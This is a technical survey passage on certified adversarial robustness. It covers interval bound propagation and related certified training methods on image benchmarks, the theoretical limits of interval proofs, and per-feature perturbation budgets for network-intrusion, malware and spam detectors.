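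Two kinds of method recover the lost information. One is linear relaxation, as in CROWN, which bounds each ReLU by a straight line in its input instead of by a constant. On $[-0.2,\ 0.2]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is at most $0.5t + 0.1$. Adding the lines for $t = x_1 - x_2$ and $t = x_2 - x_1$ cancels the features and leaves 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1, which is its exact minimum here.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU outputs zero and the margin is at least 0.1. The other case is the same with the features swapped. Given enough time, this method always reaches an answer, but each ReLU whose input could be on either side of zero (an unstable neuron) can double the number of cases. Researchers usually stop the verifier after a fixed time per image, often 1,000 seconds, and count any unfinished image as unproved.

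### Attacks that use the bounds

Branch and bound can also find attacks. The verifier discards every part of the box where the lower bound on the margin is positive and keeps searching the rest, so with enough time it finds either a proof of robustness or a mislabelled point. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, combined this kind of search with PGD to test networks trained for provable robustness, and found the combination slightly stronger than AutoAttack on these networks.

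Gowal and colleagues give an example of a gradient attack missing an adversarial image. They ran PGD on a handwritten 8 for 200 steps from ten random starts with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a 2. The example covers one image and one small network, so it doesn't show how often PGD misses an attack.

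### Training on the worst-case bound

An ordinary network usually has such loose interval bounds that IBP proves nothing useful about it. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained the network to have tight ones. They take the lower end of the correct class's score and the upper end of every other score, and compute the loss as if the network had produced those values. This loss is at least as high as the true worst case in the box, while the loss at the point that PGD finds is at most as high:

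$$L_{\text{PGD}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, but the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations may stay high. Training on the interval bound reduces an upper bound on that maximum.

Starting with the full box doesn't work, because the bounds are very loose at first. Gowal and colleagues start with $\varepsilon = 0$ and widen the box slowly. They also begin with ordinary training and gradually shift weight to the worst-case loss:

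$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

with $\kappa$ falling from 1 to 0.5. Their tests showed that the gradual widening was necessary. It can take up much of the training. Mao and colleagues spent 80 of their 160 epochs on it for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs.

The trained network has much tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10, for perturbations of up to 8/255, intervals alone bounded the worst-case error at 68.44%, and an exact solver that needs far more computation lowered that only to 67.96%. Training with IBP was also fast. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with an earlier method that used tighter bounds.

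Larger problems were much harder. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues proved robustness to perturbations of up to 1/255 for 6.13% of the images. The network's clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 48.48% for an adversarially trained one. With a thousand classes, even 6% is well above chance, and at the time nobody else had formally proved any such robustness on ImageNet.

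### Mixing bounds with attacks

The accuracy loss comes largely from how a network makes its bounds tight. Since $|W|r$ adds up absolute weights, contributions that would cancel for any real input all widen the interval, and the excess grows with depth. To keep the intervals narrow, training has to restrict the weights severely and switch many neurons off. More recent methods relax this pressure by using an attack for part of the work:

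- **SABR** runs PGD first, then propagates a small box around the point it finds, instead of the full box. In Mao and colleagues' best settings for CIFAR-10, the small box was a tenth as wide as the full one at 2/255 and seven tenths as wide at 8/255.
- **TAPS** cuts the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs PGD on the second, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other.
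- **MTL-IBP** computes both losses and adds them with fixed weights. The best weight on the interval loss was only 0.01 at 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255.

None of these training losses is still a true upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network against the full box.

The newer networks do depend much more on that verifier. Mao and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured how many test images three increasingly expensive checks could certify:

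| Training | Clean | Intervals alone | With linear bounds | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MTL-IBP has the best certified accuracy, but interval propagation alone can certify almost none of the inputs counted in that figure. A developer who wants a quick check on every incoming input would do far better with plain IBP, despite its lower scores.

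### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

The latest broad comparison is *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and earlier papers had each picked one trade-off. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search of 300 trials per method and benchmark to find the best trade-offs, and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures.

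The table gives their results for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using the more certifiable of the two settings they list. The first two rows and TAPS come from Mao and colleagues. All rows use a seven-layer convolutional network. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for the final output and intervals for everything before it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack part of MTL-IBP with an adversarially trained teacher network. The network being trained has to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

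| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | 91.27% | – | 47.96% | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% | 46.78% | about 0% |
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
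| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 28.64% | 21.58% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Certified accuracy has improved more for small boxes than for large ones. Gowal and colleagues certified about 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 in 2018, and the best figure is now 65%. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 32% to 36%. All six certified methods are within 1.5 points of each other at that size, and Mao and colleagues found that retraining the same method with a different random seed typically changes the result by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger boxes has stalled. Plain IBP is still among the best choices at 8/255 for a developer who puts clean accuracy first.

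The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues checked six networks at 8/255 and found that 5,206 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified by any of them. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. Combining several such networks would therefore help much less than their individual scores suggest.

SortNet, a different architecture whose output can't change faster than its input, does better at this budget. Melis and colleagues list it at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

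All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images instead, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but they compare AD-CERT with older MTL-IBP figures. With the settings that Kaulen and colleagues found, MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by about 2.5 points at nearly the same clean accuracy.

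### What the proof costs compared with adversarial training

The "about 0%" for adversarial training means that the verifier could not prove robustness, which isn't evidence that attacks succeed. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, and it certified none of them. With so small a sample, a true certification rate as high as 26% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, if the images were typical. But adversarially trained networks are known to be hard to verify, because they have many more unstable neurons and so give the verifier far more cases to check. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the share of unstable neurons under plain IBP was about a third of the share under a strong form of adversarial training.

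Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its clean accuracy. In the table, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about 9 points lower than that of PGD training at 2/255, about 25 points lower at 8/255, and 7 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. Measured robustness falls much less. Melis and colleagues found that, on the same three tests, the AD-CERT networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.0, 5.3 and 2.0 points lower than that of their adversarially trained teachers.

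On this small network, certified training can match plain PGD training under attack. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network kept 36.02% accuracy under attack, about the same as the PGD-trained network. They could prove a robust accuracy of 35.41%, so the true figure is known to within about 0.6 points. But adversarial training benefits much more from larger networks and additional data, and the strongest CIFAR-10 networks keep about twice the MTL-IBP network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

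On MNIST, certified training sacrifices very little accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Kaulen and colleagues' IBP network had 98.52% clean accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network had 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the IBP network's certified accuracy.

Certified training is often cheaper than adversarial training, but verification can take longer than either. These are Mao and colleagues' times for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, with different cards for the two budgets:

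| Training | 2/255: training | 2/255: verification | 8/255: training | 8/255: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 8 hours | – | 18 hours | – |
| IBP | 3 hours | 36 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| MTL-IBP | 10 hours | 75 hours | 6 hours | 16 hours |

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, verification takes an average of 27 seconds per test image. Much of this time goes to images that the verifier never certifies. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time for all their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the comparison between methods did not change. They argue that researchers should now aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of running the verifier for longer to certify a few more images.

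Interval-based certificates also do much better on this kind of box than randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over random draws. The best smoothing results that Mao and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 are 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

### Networks built for interval data

Some researchers use intervals to represent imprecise data rather than to defend against attacks. For example, a sensor may be accurate only to within a known error. The network must then give a useful answer for every value the true reading might have, which is mathematically the same requirement as robustness within a box.

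In their 2019 paper, Sadeghi and colleagues write that because their training method accepts uncertain data, adversarial examples from a common attack model "can be trivially accounted for". The developer would treat the attacker's budget as measurement error. This reasonably describes the training problem, but their experiments cover a test function and an engineering problem, so they don't show how accurate such a network would be as an image classifier or how well it would resist attack. Their guarantee concerns how reliable the predicted intervals are across new data, and doesn't certify a label for each input.

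Betancourt and Muhanna also make the weights intervals. They tested their network on predicting a number from air-pollution readings with sensor error. Training was difficult because interval gradients are more likely to become extremely large. They had to order the calculations so that each variable appeared as few times as possible.

The method in *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty* (Guel and Ceberio, 2026) is closer to the box defence. Guel and Ceberio widened every pixel of MNIST digits by a known $\varepsilon$, propagated the intervals through a network with ordinary weights, and trained it to tell two classes apart. They asked whether the output intervals are informative, for instance whether wide intervals go with wrong answers. They compute the loss at both ends of the output and train on the midpoint, usually with a penalty for wide intervals. This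 gives less weight to the worst case than Gowal and colleagues' loss does, because a lower loss at the favourable end also counts as an improvement. A network trained this way might therefore give well-calibrated intervals and still be hard to certify.

The same calculations can bound the output of networks that stand in for slow simulations of physical systems. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does this with IBP and CROWN, both taken from robustness research. It selects CROWN for its tighter bounds, but reports that the standard CROWN software needs much more memory than IBP.

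In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues apply whole-set training to networks that learn to control a system by trial and error. They pass the set of perturbed inputs through the network and penalise the size of the output set, so that a small input error can't cause a large change in the action. Verifiers could then prove the behaviour safe for perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training. This result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because a controller outputs a continuous action and has no class boundary to avoid.

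### Intervals through spline networks

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, extend interval training to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs). An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and applies a fixed function such as the ReLU to the sum. A KAN learns a separate curve $\phi_{ij}$, called a spline, for every connection and adds up the results. For inputs in $[l_i, u_i]$, the range of output $j$ is

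$$\Big[\ \sum_i \min_{t \in [l_i, u_i]} \phi_{ij}(t),\ \ \sum_i \max_{t \in [l_i, u_i]} \phi_{ij}(t)\ \Big].$$

A spline can rise and fall within an interval, so the software has to find the true minimum and maximum of every curve over that interval, or the proof is wrong. Checking only the two ends can miss a peak. If a curve is 0 at 0.4, 1 at 0.5 and 0 again at 0.6, the ends give a range of $[0,\ 0]$ when the curve actually reaches 1.

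The benchmark compares interval training, adversarial training and randomised smoothing on three KAN designs, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It tests them with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The certified results are for smoothing under the $\ell_2$ norm, so the evidence for interval training comes from attacks rather than from interval proofs. Meymani and Razavi-Far also describe an earlier study from 2025 in which an adversarially trained KAN did better than one designed to provide certificates.

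### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Some of the looseness is unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line: −2 and 2 are negative, and 0 is positive. A simple network that gets them right is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1, so the middle point is safe for any budget below 1. Interval arithmetic on $[-a,\ a]$ gives each ReLU a maximum of $a$ and puts the output's lower bound at $1 - 2a$, so it can prove safety only for budgets below 0.5. As in the earlier example, the bound is loose because it assumes both ReLUs reach their maximum together, when they can't both be positive at once.

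A cleverer network could do better than 0.5, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape can get all the way to 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a network could be proved correct for every budget below 1 around all three points.
2. Its output would have to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it would be exactly 0 at both.
3. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two separate points, interval arithmetic already includes that output for some smaller interval strictly between them.
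4. For that smaller interval, the computed range contains 0, so the proof fails.

They also give a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If points spaced 2 apart on a line have alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove any such network correct with budget $\alpha$ once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine points for $\alpha = 0.5$. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of such points robustly, so the restriction comes entirely from requiring an interval proof.

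Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present these theorems as an explanation for the low certified accuracies seen in practice. The three-point theorem concerns boxes that reach the midpoint between two classes. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than 16/255 in at least one pixel, so their 8/255 boxes are well separated. Earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite also shows that networks with good interval bounds exist for a very wide range of functions. It is still not known whether training can find one that is also accurate.

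### Tighter bounds can train worse

Training with tighter bounds has mostly failed as a remedy. Mao and colleagues report that more precise methods often lead to worse networks, and that the least precise one, the plain interval box, is still the most effective for training. They cite a 2022 paper by Jovanović and colleagues, which explains that tighter bounds can make the loss jump or become very sensitive to small changes in the weights, so gradient descent makes poor progress. The interval loss is a worse estimate of the true worst case, but it changes more smoothly.

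The 2026 results suggest that whether tighter bounds help depends on the size of the box. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certifies 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images and plain IBP 55.99%. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certifies about one percentage point fewer than plain IBP. CROWN-IBP has a setting that controls how much of the tighter bound remains at the end of training, and the values Kaulen and colleagues found in their search kept much of it at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Some of the earlier evidence against tighter bounds may therefore have come from poor tuning, at least for small boxes.

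### Outside the box

A certificate for 8/255 no longer applies once an attacker changes even a single pixel by 9/255.

It also gives little protection under other norms. The box contains every change with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but that is only a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Enlarging the box to contain a whole $\ell_2$ ball doesn't work either. Mao and colleagues point out that for a radius of 1, the smallest such box lets every pixel take any value, so no useful guarantee can be proved.

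Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training. Certified training often helped with local damage such as blur and noise, but certified and adversarially trained networks both did worse than ordinary ones when the brightness of the whole image changed. Making an image brighter by 0.4 moves most of its pixels outside even the large 0.3 box.

*Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) studies how large a box around a given input can be while the guarantee still holds. If the box extends equally far in every direction, a verifier can narrow down that single distance with a few checks. If each feature can have its own interval, the box may be much larger, since the network may tolerate big changes to one feature and almost none to another. But Papamichail and colleagues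 proved that finding the best such box is intractable in general. Their method instead finds a box that can't be extended any further without losing the guarantee, though a larger one with different proportions may exist.

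## Intervals in tabular and security data

Unlike the pixels of an image, the features of network traffic, software files and loan applications have different units, and an attacker cannot change all of them. A network flow record, which summarises one exchange between two machines, may list a duration in seconds, a packet count and a port number. A single $\varepsilon$ would treat an extra second, an extra packet and a move to the next port as equally large changes.

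Attackers also can't change every feature. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Android malware that stops working without permission to read the phone's location. Other features depend on one another. In a German dataset of loan applications, the amount borrowed and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, so a large change to only one would look odd.

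*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts flow features into three groups. Attackers directly control the duration and the number of packets and bytes they send. Totals and rates follow from those choices. The protocol, the ports and the other machine's replies are fixed.

### A flow with three intervals

Suppose an attack sends 10 packets in 10 seconds. The attacker can add up to two dummy packets but can't remove any, because the attack needs all 10. The attacker can also stretch the flow by up to a second.

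| Feature | Original value | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Duration $D$ | 10 s | 10 to 11 s |
| Packets sent $P$ | 10 | 10, 11 or 12 |
| Packets per second $R$ | 1 | 0.91 to 1.20 |

No single $\varepsilon$ gives these ranges. Allowing two more packets requires $\varepsilon = 2$, which would also let the rate fall to −1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the range for the rate is about right, but the packet count can't change because it has to be a whole number.

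Separate intervals solve that problem but still treat the features as independent. Suppose a detector flags a flow as malicious when

$$s = 10R + D - P - 8$$

is positive. The original flow scores 2. The lowest score in the box is −0.91, at $R = 0.91$, $D = 10$ and $P = 12$, so interval propagation can't prove that the detector will catch every version of the attack. But 12 packets in 10 seconds is a rate of 1.2, so that flow can't exist. Among flows with $R = P/D$, the lowest score is about 1.91.

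The developer can recover the proof by treating each packet count as a separate case. With 12 packets, for example, the rate must be between 1.09 and 1.20. The lower bounds on the score for 10, 11 and 12 packets are then 1.09, 1.00 and 0.91, all positive.

A network flow that is possible may still be useless to the attacker. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, discuss the shortest and longest gaps between packets. In any traffic, the shortest gap can't exceed the longest. An attack that overloads a server with rapid requests also needs short gaps. If the attacker lengthens them too much, the flow no longer does any harm, and a detector is right to label it benign.

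### A2PM

The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) learns its intervals from recorded traffic. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* describes two kinds of pattern, which the method fits separately to each class of attack:

1. The interval pattern records the lowest and highest value of each numerical feature. It picks features at random and moves each up or down by 10% to 30% of its recorded range, stopping at the ends. If flows in a class last between 5 and 25 seconds, one step changes the duration by 2 to 6 seconds.
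2. The combination pattern records which categories occur together, such as a connection state and its history. It swaps one recorded combination for another and leaves chosen features, such as the port and protocol, alone.

For traffic that arrives in batches, A2PM can update each end of an interval as a running average:

$$M_{\text{new}} = k\,M_{\text{old}} + (1-k)\max(\text{batch}).$$

With $k = 0.9$, an old maximum of 25 seconds and a new flow of 45 seconds give an updated maximum of 27 seconds. The "valid" interval therefore excludes the 45-second flow, even though it occurred.

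As an attack, A2PM perturbs malicious flows for up to 50 rounds and checks only which label the detector returns. As a defence, the developer adds one perturbed copy of every malicious flow to the training data. This defence is closer to interval sampling than to standard adversarial training, because A2PM takes random steps and doesn't search for the highest loss.

The experiments used more than a million flows from each of two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 (an office network) and IoT-23 (connected devices). On the office network data, a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, both started above 99% accuracy. One round of using A2PM to make malicious flows look benign cut the neural network's accuracy by about 15% and the forest's by about 33%. After training with perturbed copies, the forest kept an accuracy of 99.91% through all 50 rounds.

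On IoT-23, the ordinary forest settled at about 86% under the same attack, while the forest trained with perturbed copies stayed above 99%. This training helped much less on IoT-23 when the attack could target any wrong label, including that of another attack type.

A2PM generated both the training copies and the test attacks, so the 99.91% is evidence of robustness to more perturbations of the same kind. An attacker who searched for the forest's weak points might do much better. Vitorino and colleagues also used A2PM for both training and testing in their later study of four tree-based detectors.

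A2PM's examples are more realistic than those of the image attacks it was compared with, one of which gave a single flow two destination ports. But A2PM's published example of an altered flow from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server with long connections, is also inconsistent. The last two rows below follow from the first three.

| | Original flow | After A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 s | 119.0 s |
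| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Average gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by the gaps | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The original figures consistently give a count of nine packets. The altered ones give two different counts, neither a whole number, so no real flow could have produced them. The interval pattern suits features that don't depend on one another, but the experiments applied it to all numerical features.

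### Different budgets for different features

Erdemir and colleagues stay closer to standard adversarial training. They run PGD with the constraint

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ sets how much of the budget each change uses. If $\Omega$ is diagonal, feature $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. The developer can choose these weights from each feature's importance, or mask the features that attackers can't change.

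They can also build $\Omega$ from the covariance of the data, which turns the constraint into a limit on Mahalanobis distance. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47. The allowed set is an ellipsoid instead of a box, so it can allow larger changes that follow the correlation than changes that go against it.

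The most realistic tests used malware. An ordinary network detected 11.1% of malicious PDFs altered by EvadeML, which adds, removes and swaps objects in the file itself. Training with equal budgets raised this to 87.4%, and using the covariance of benign files raised it to 92.9%. Clean accuracy was just under 98% for both. The altered files came from an existing collection, so the attack probably wasn't adapted to these networks.

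For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes without changing what the program did, and this affected only three groups of features. Masking all other features worked best overall. Using the covariance of benign files came close in most tests and required no knowledge of the attack. On loan applications, unequal budgets also beat equal ones at every size tested, but that test had only 155 attacked examples.

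The spam experiment used Twitter accounts described by 31 features. The table gives clean accuracy and the share of attacked spam accounts that each network still detected, for training perturbations with an average $\ell_2$ size of 1:

| Training budget | Clean | FGSM, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 86.46% | 32.98% | 52.77% | 53.22% |
| From the covariance of legitimate accounts | 87.64% | 79.85% | 61.89% | 88.75% |

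The gain is 47 points against single-step FGSM but only 9 against Carlini–Wagner. These attacks came from a public toolkit, mostly with default settings, and ignored the dependencies between features. The results support unequal budgets over equal ones, but they don't show how well either network would resist an attacker who knew the budget.

### Certificates for unequal budgets

Erdemir and colleagues also adapted two certification methods to unequal budgets. The first uses linear bounds on each ReLU. They applied it to 1,000 spam accounts with $\varepsilon = 0.3$:

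| Training budget | Certified for equal budgets | Certified for covariance budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 34.72% | 80.2% |
| From the covariance of legitimate accounts | 42.95% | 81.3% |

They describe the covariance certificates as tighter, but the two columns cover different sets of changes, so a higher percentage in the second may only mean that its set contains fewer harmful changes. Comparisons within a column are fair, and the new training gains 8 points in the first column and 1 point in the second.

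The second method is randomised smoothing with noise shaped by the covariance. Rescaling the features turns this into smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise. The new training raised the certified share from 66.45% to 90.11% with covariance-shaped noise, and from 50.96% to 61.8% with equal noise across features.

Interval propagation needs no new theory to give each feature its own half-width $r$, which can be zero for a port number. Certificates from interval propagation seem to be scarce for intrusion detectors, though. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* obtained its certified results for network traffic from a vote over noisy copies of each input.

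### A game with a restricted attacker

Text is harder to describe with intervals, because language models represent it as long lists of numbers with no separate meanings. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, limit the angle between the original and altered lists instead. They treat training as a game in which the learner first chooses the classifier's weights $w$, and the attacker then alters some examples $X$:

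$$\min_w \max_{X \in S(w)} F(w, X).$$

Here $F$ is the learner's loss, and $S(w)$ is the set of alterations that best serve the attacker's goal while keeping each altered sample's cosine similarity to its original above a threshold. If several are equally good for the attacker, the learner prepares for the one that gives it the highest loss. In the standard min-max objective, the attacker's only goal is to maximise the learner's loss.

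In one example, a rewording of a fraudulent email that kept its message had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of random letters had 0.735. The random letters evaded the classifier more successfully, so an attacker without the limit would choose them, although they would be useless for fraud. The earlier game in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) had no such limit.

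Benfield and colleagues trained on the 2,000 earliest messages in each of two collections, emails and Amazon reviews, and tested on later years. The restricted game beat ordinary training in every year and gave more consistent results than the unrestricted one. But they chose the best settings separately for each test year, which makes the comparison too favourable. The loosest threshold, 0.9, did worst.

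The test messages were feasible, since people had really sent them. But their senders hadn't seen this classifier, so the test measures how well it handles gradual change in spam. The similarity limit restricts only the angle, so it allows the whole list of numbers to be multiplied by ten. Many lists within the limit may also not correspond to any real email.

### Choosing models at random

Some defences for security data do not run attacks during training. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) starts from a weakness of random forests. In a forest of 100 trees trained to detect spam, nine of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees, so an attacker could concentrate on those nine.

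The method penalises features that, if changed, would often turn a malicious label into a benign one. This spreads the trees' decisions over more features. It then groups trees that share many features. For each email, the system draws five trees at random from each of ten groups and takes a vote.

Attackers who changed up to four features evaded the ordinary forest 64% of the time and the new system 35% of the time. On network traffic with 14 features, attackers who changed three evaded the ordinary forest 95% of the time and the new system 55% of the time. The new system detected unaltered attacks about as well as the ordinary forest did.

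The test used a simple attack. The attacker probed the system to find which features mattered, then replaced each one's value with its average in legitimate data, in the same order for every email or flow. Even the attacker who knew the models used this fixed order. A stronger attacker could search for the best changes to each email and average over many draws of trees, as EOT does for random inputs. The test also treated all features as equally easy to change and didn't check whether the altered flows were possible.

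Yang and Chen also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. If changing any $k$ features can affect at most $t$ of the $M$ trees, an input with at least $M/2 + t$ votes for "malicious" can't lose its majority. The guarantee covers changes of any size, so it needs no intervals. But if one feature can affect 80 of 100 trees, an input would need 130 votes out of 100, so the guarantee applies to no input.

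### Allowing the answer "uncertain"

*Evidential classification for defending against adversarial attacks on network traffic* (Beechey, Lambotharan and Kyriakopoulos, 2023) describes a classifier that is trained only on unperturbed data and can output "uncertain" when its evidence is ambiguous. On two classes of altered malicious traffic, misclassification fell from 70.53% to 13.09% and from 99.67% to 1.33%.

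Those figures don't count an "uncertain" answer as a mistake, so the system did not necessarily identify the rest correctly. Someone still has to examine the traffic labelled "uncertain", and the method is only practical if few ordinary flows get that label.

Beechey and colleagues describe the attacks as moving inputs towards the nearest decision boundary, and such a classifier should treat inputs near a boundary as ambiguous. An attacker could push further past the boundary, as the overshooting attacks on region-based classification did, and the reported results don't establish whether the defence would hold. The attacker could also target the classifier's uncertainty, as in the attacks Ledda and colleagues studied.

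### Intrusion detectors in 2026

In *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with a rejection step. A second network tries to reconstruct each input, and the system rejects the input if the error is unusually large. They report up to 97.88% accuracy on clean data, 84.9% under FGSM and 81.75% under PGD.

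Before training, they convert the features to comparable scales, partly by taking logarithms. This accounts for differences in units, because an equal step on a logarithmic scale is a larger change to a larger count. But perturbations can still make rates inconsistent with durations or change fixed features. The attacks they define target only the classifier's loss. An adaptive attacker would also keep the reconstruction error low, so the reported accuracies may be too high even for attacks with the same budget.

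Debicha and colleagues pay more attention to feasibility. Their transfer attack evades detectors by delaying, adding or padding packets, which may keep the flows realistic. Their defence, another classifier trained to recognise traffic altered in this way, catches most of it. But the evidence for the defence is still weak, because the defender trained for this particular attack and the attacker hasn't adapted to the new classifier.

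### What domain knowledge adds

An expert can tell the developer which features to hold fixed, which can only increase, and which to calculate from others. In the three-feature example, adding this knowledge made the failed proof succeed without changing the detector. It can also preserve clean accuracy, because the classifier doesn't have to be robust to inputs that can't exist.

Intervals learned from data are less reliable, because they cover only what attackers have done so far. If every recorded attack lasted less than 25 seconds, A2PM won't produce one that lasts 60, but an attacker might. The mask for Windows malware has the same weakness, since an attack that changed the program's list of imported functions would fall outside it.

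An interval defines the range of input changes the detector should withstand. Even if the interval is perfectly chosen, the developer still needs a proof or a strong adaptive attack to find out how robust the detector is.
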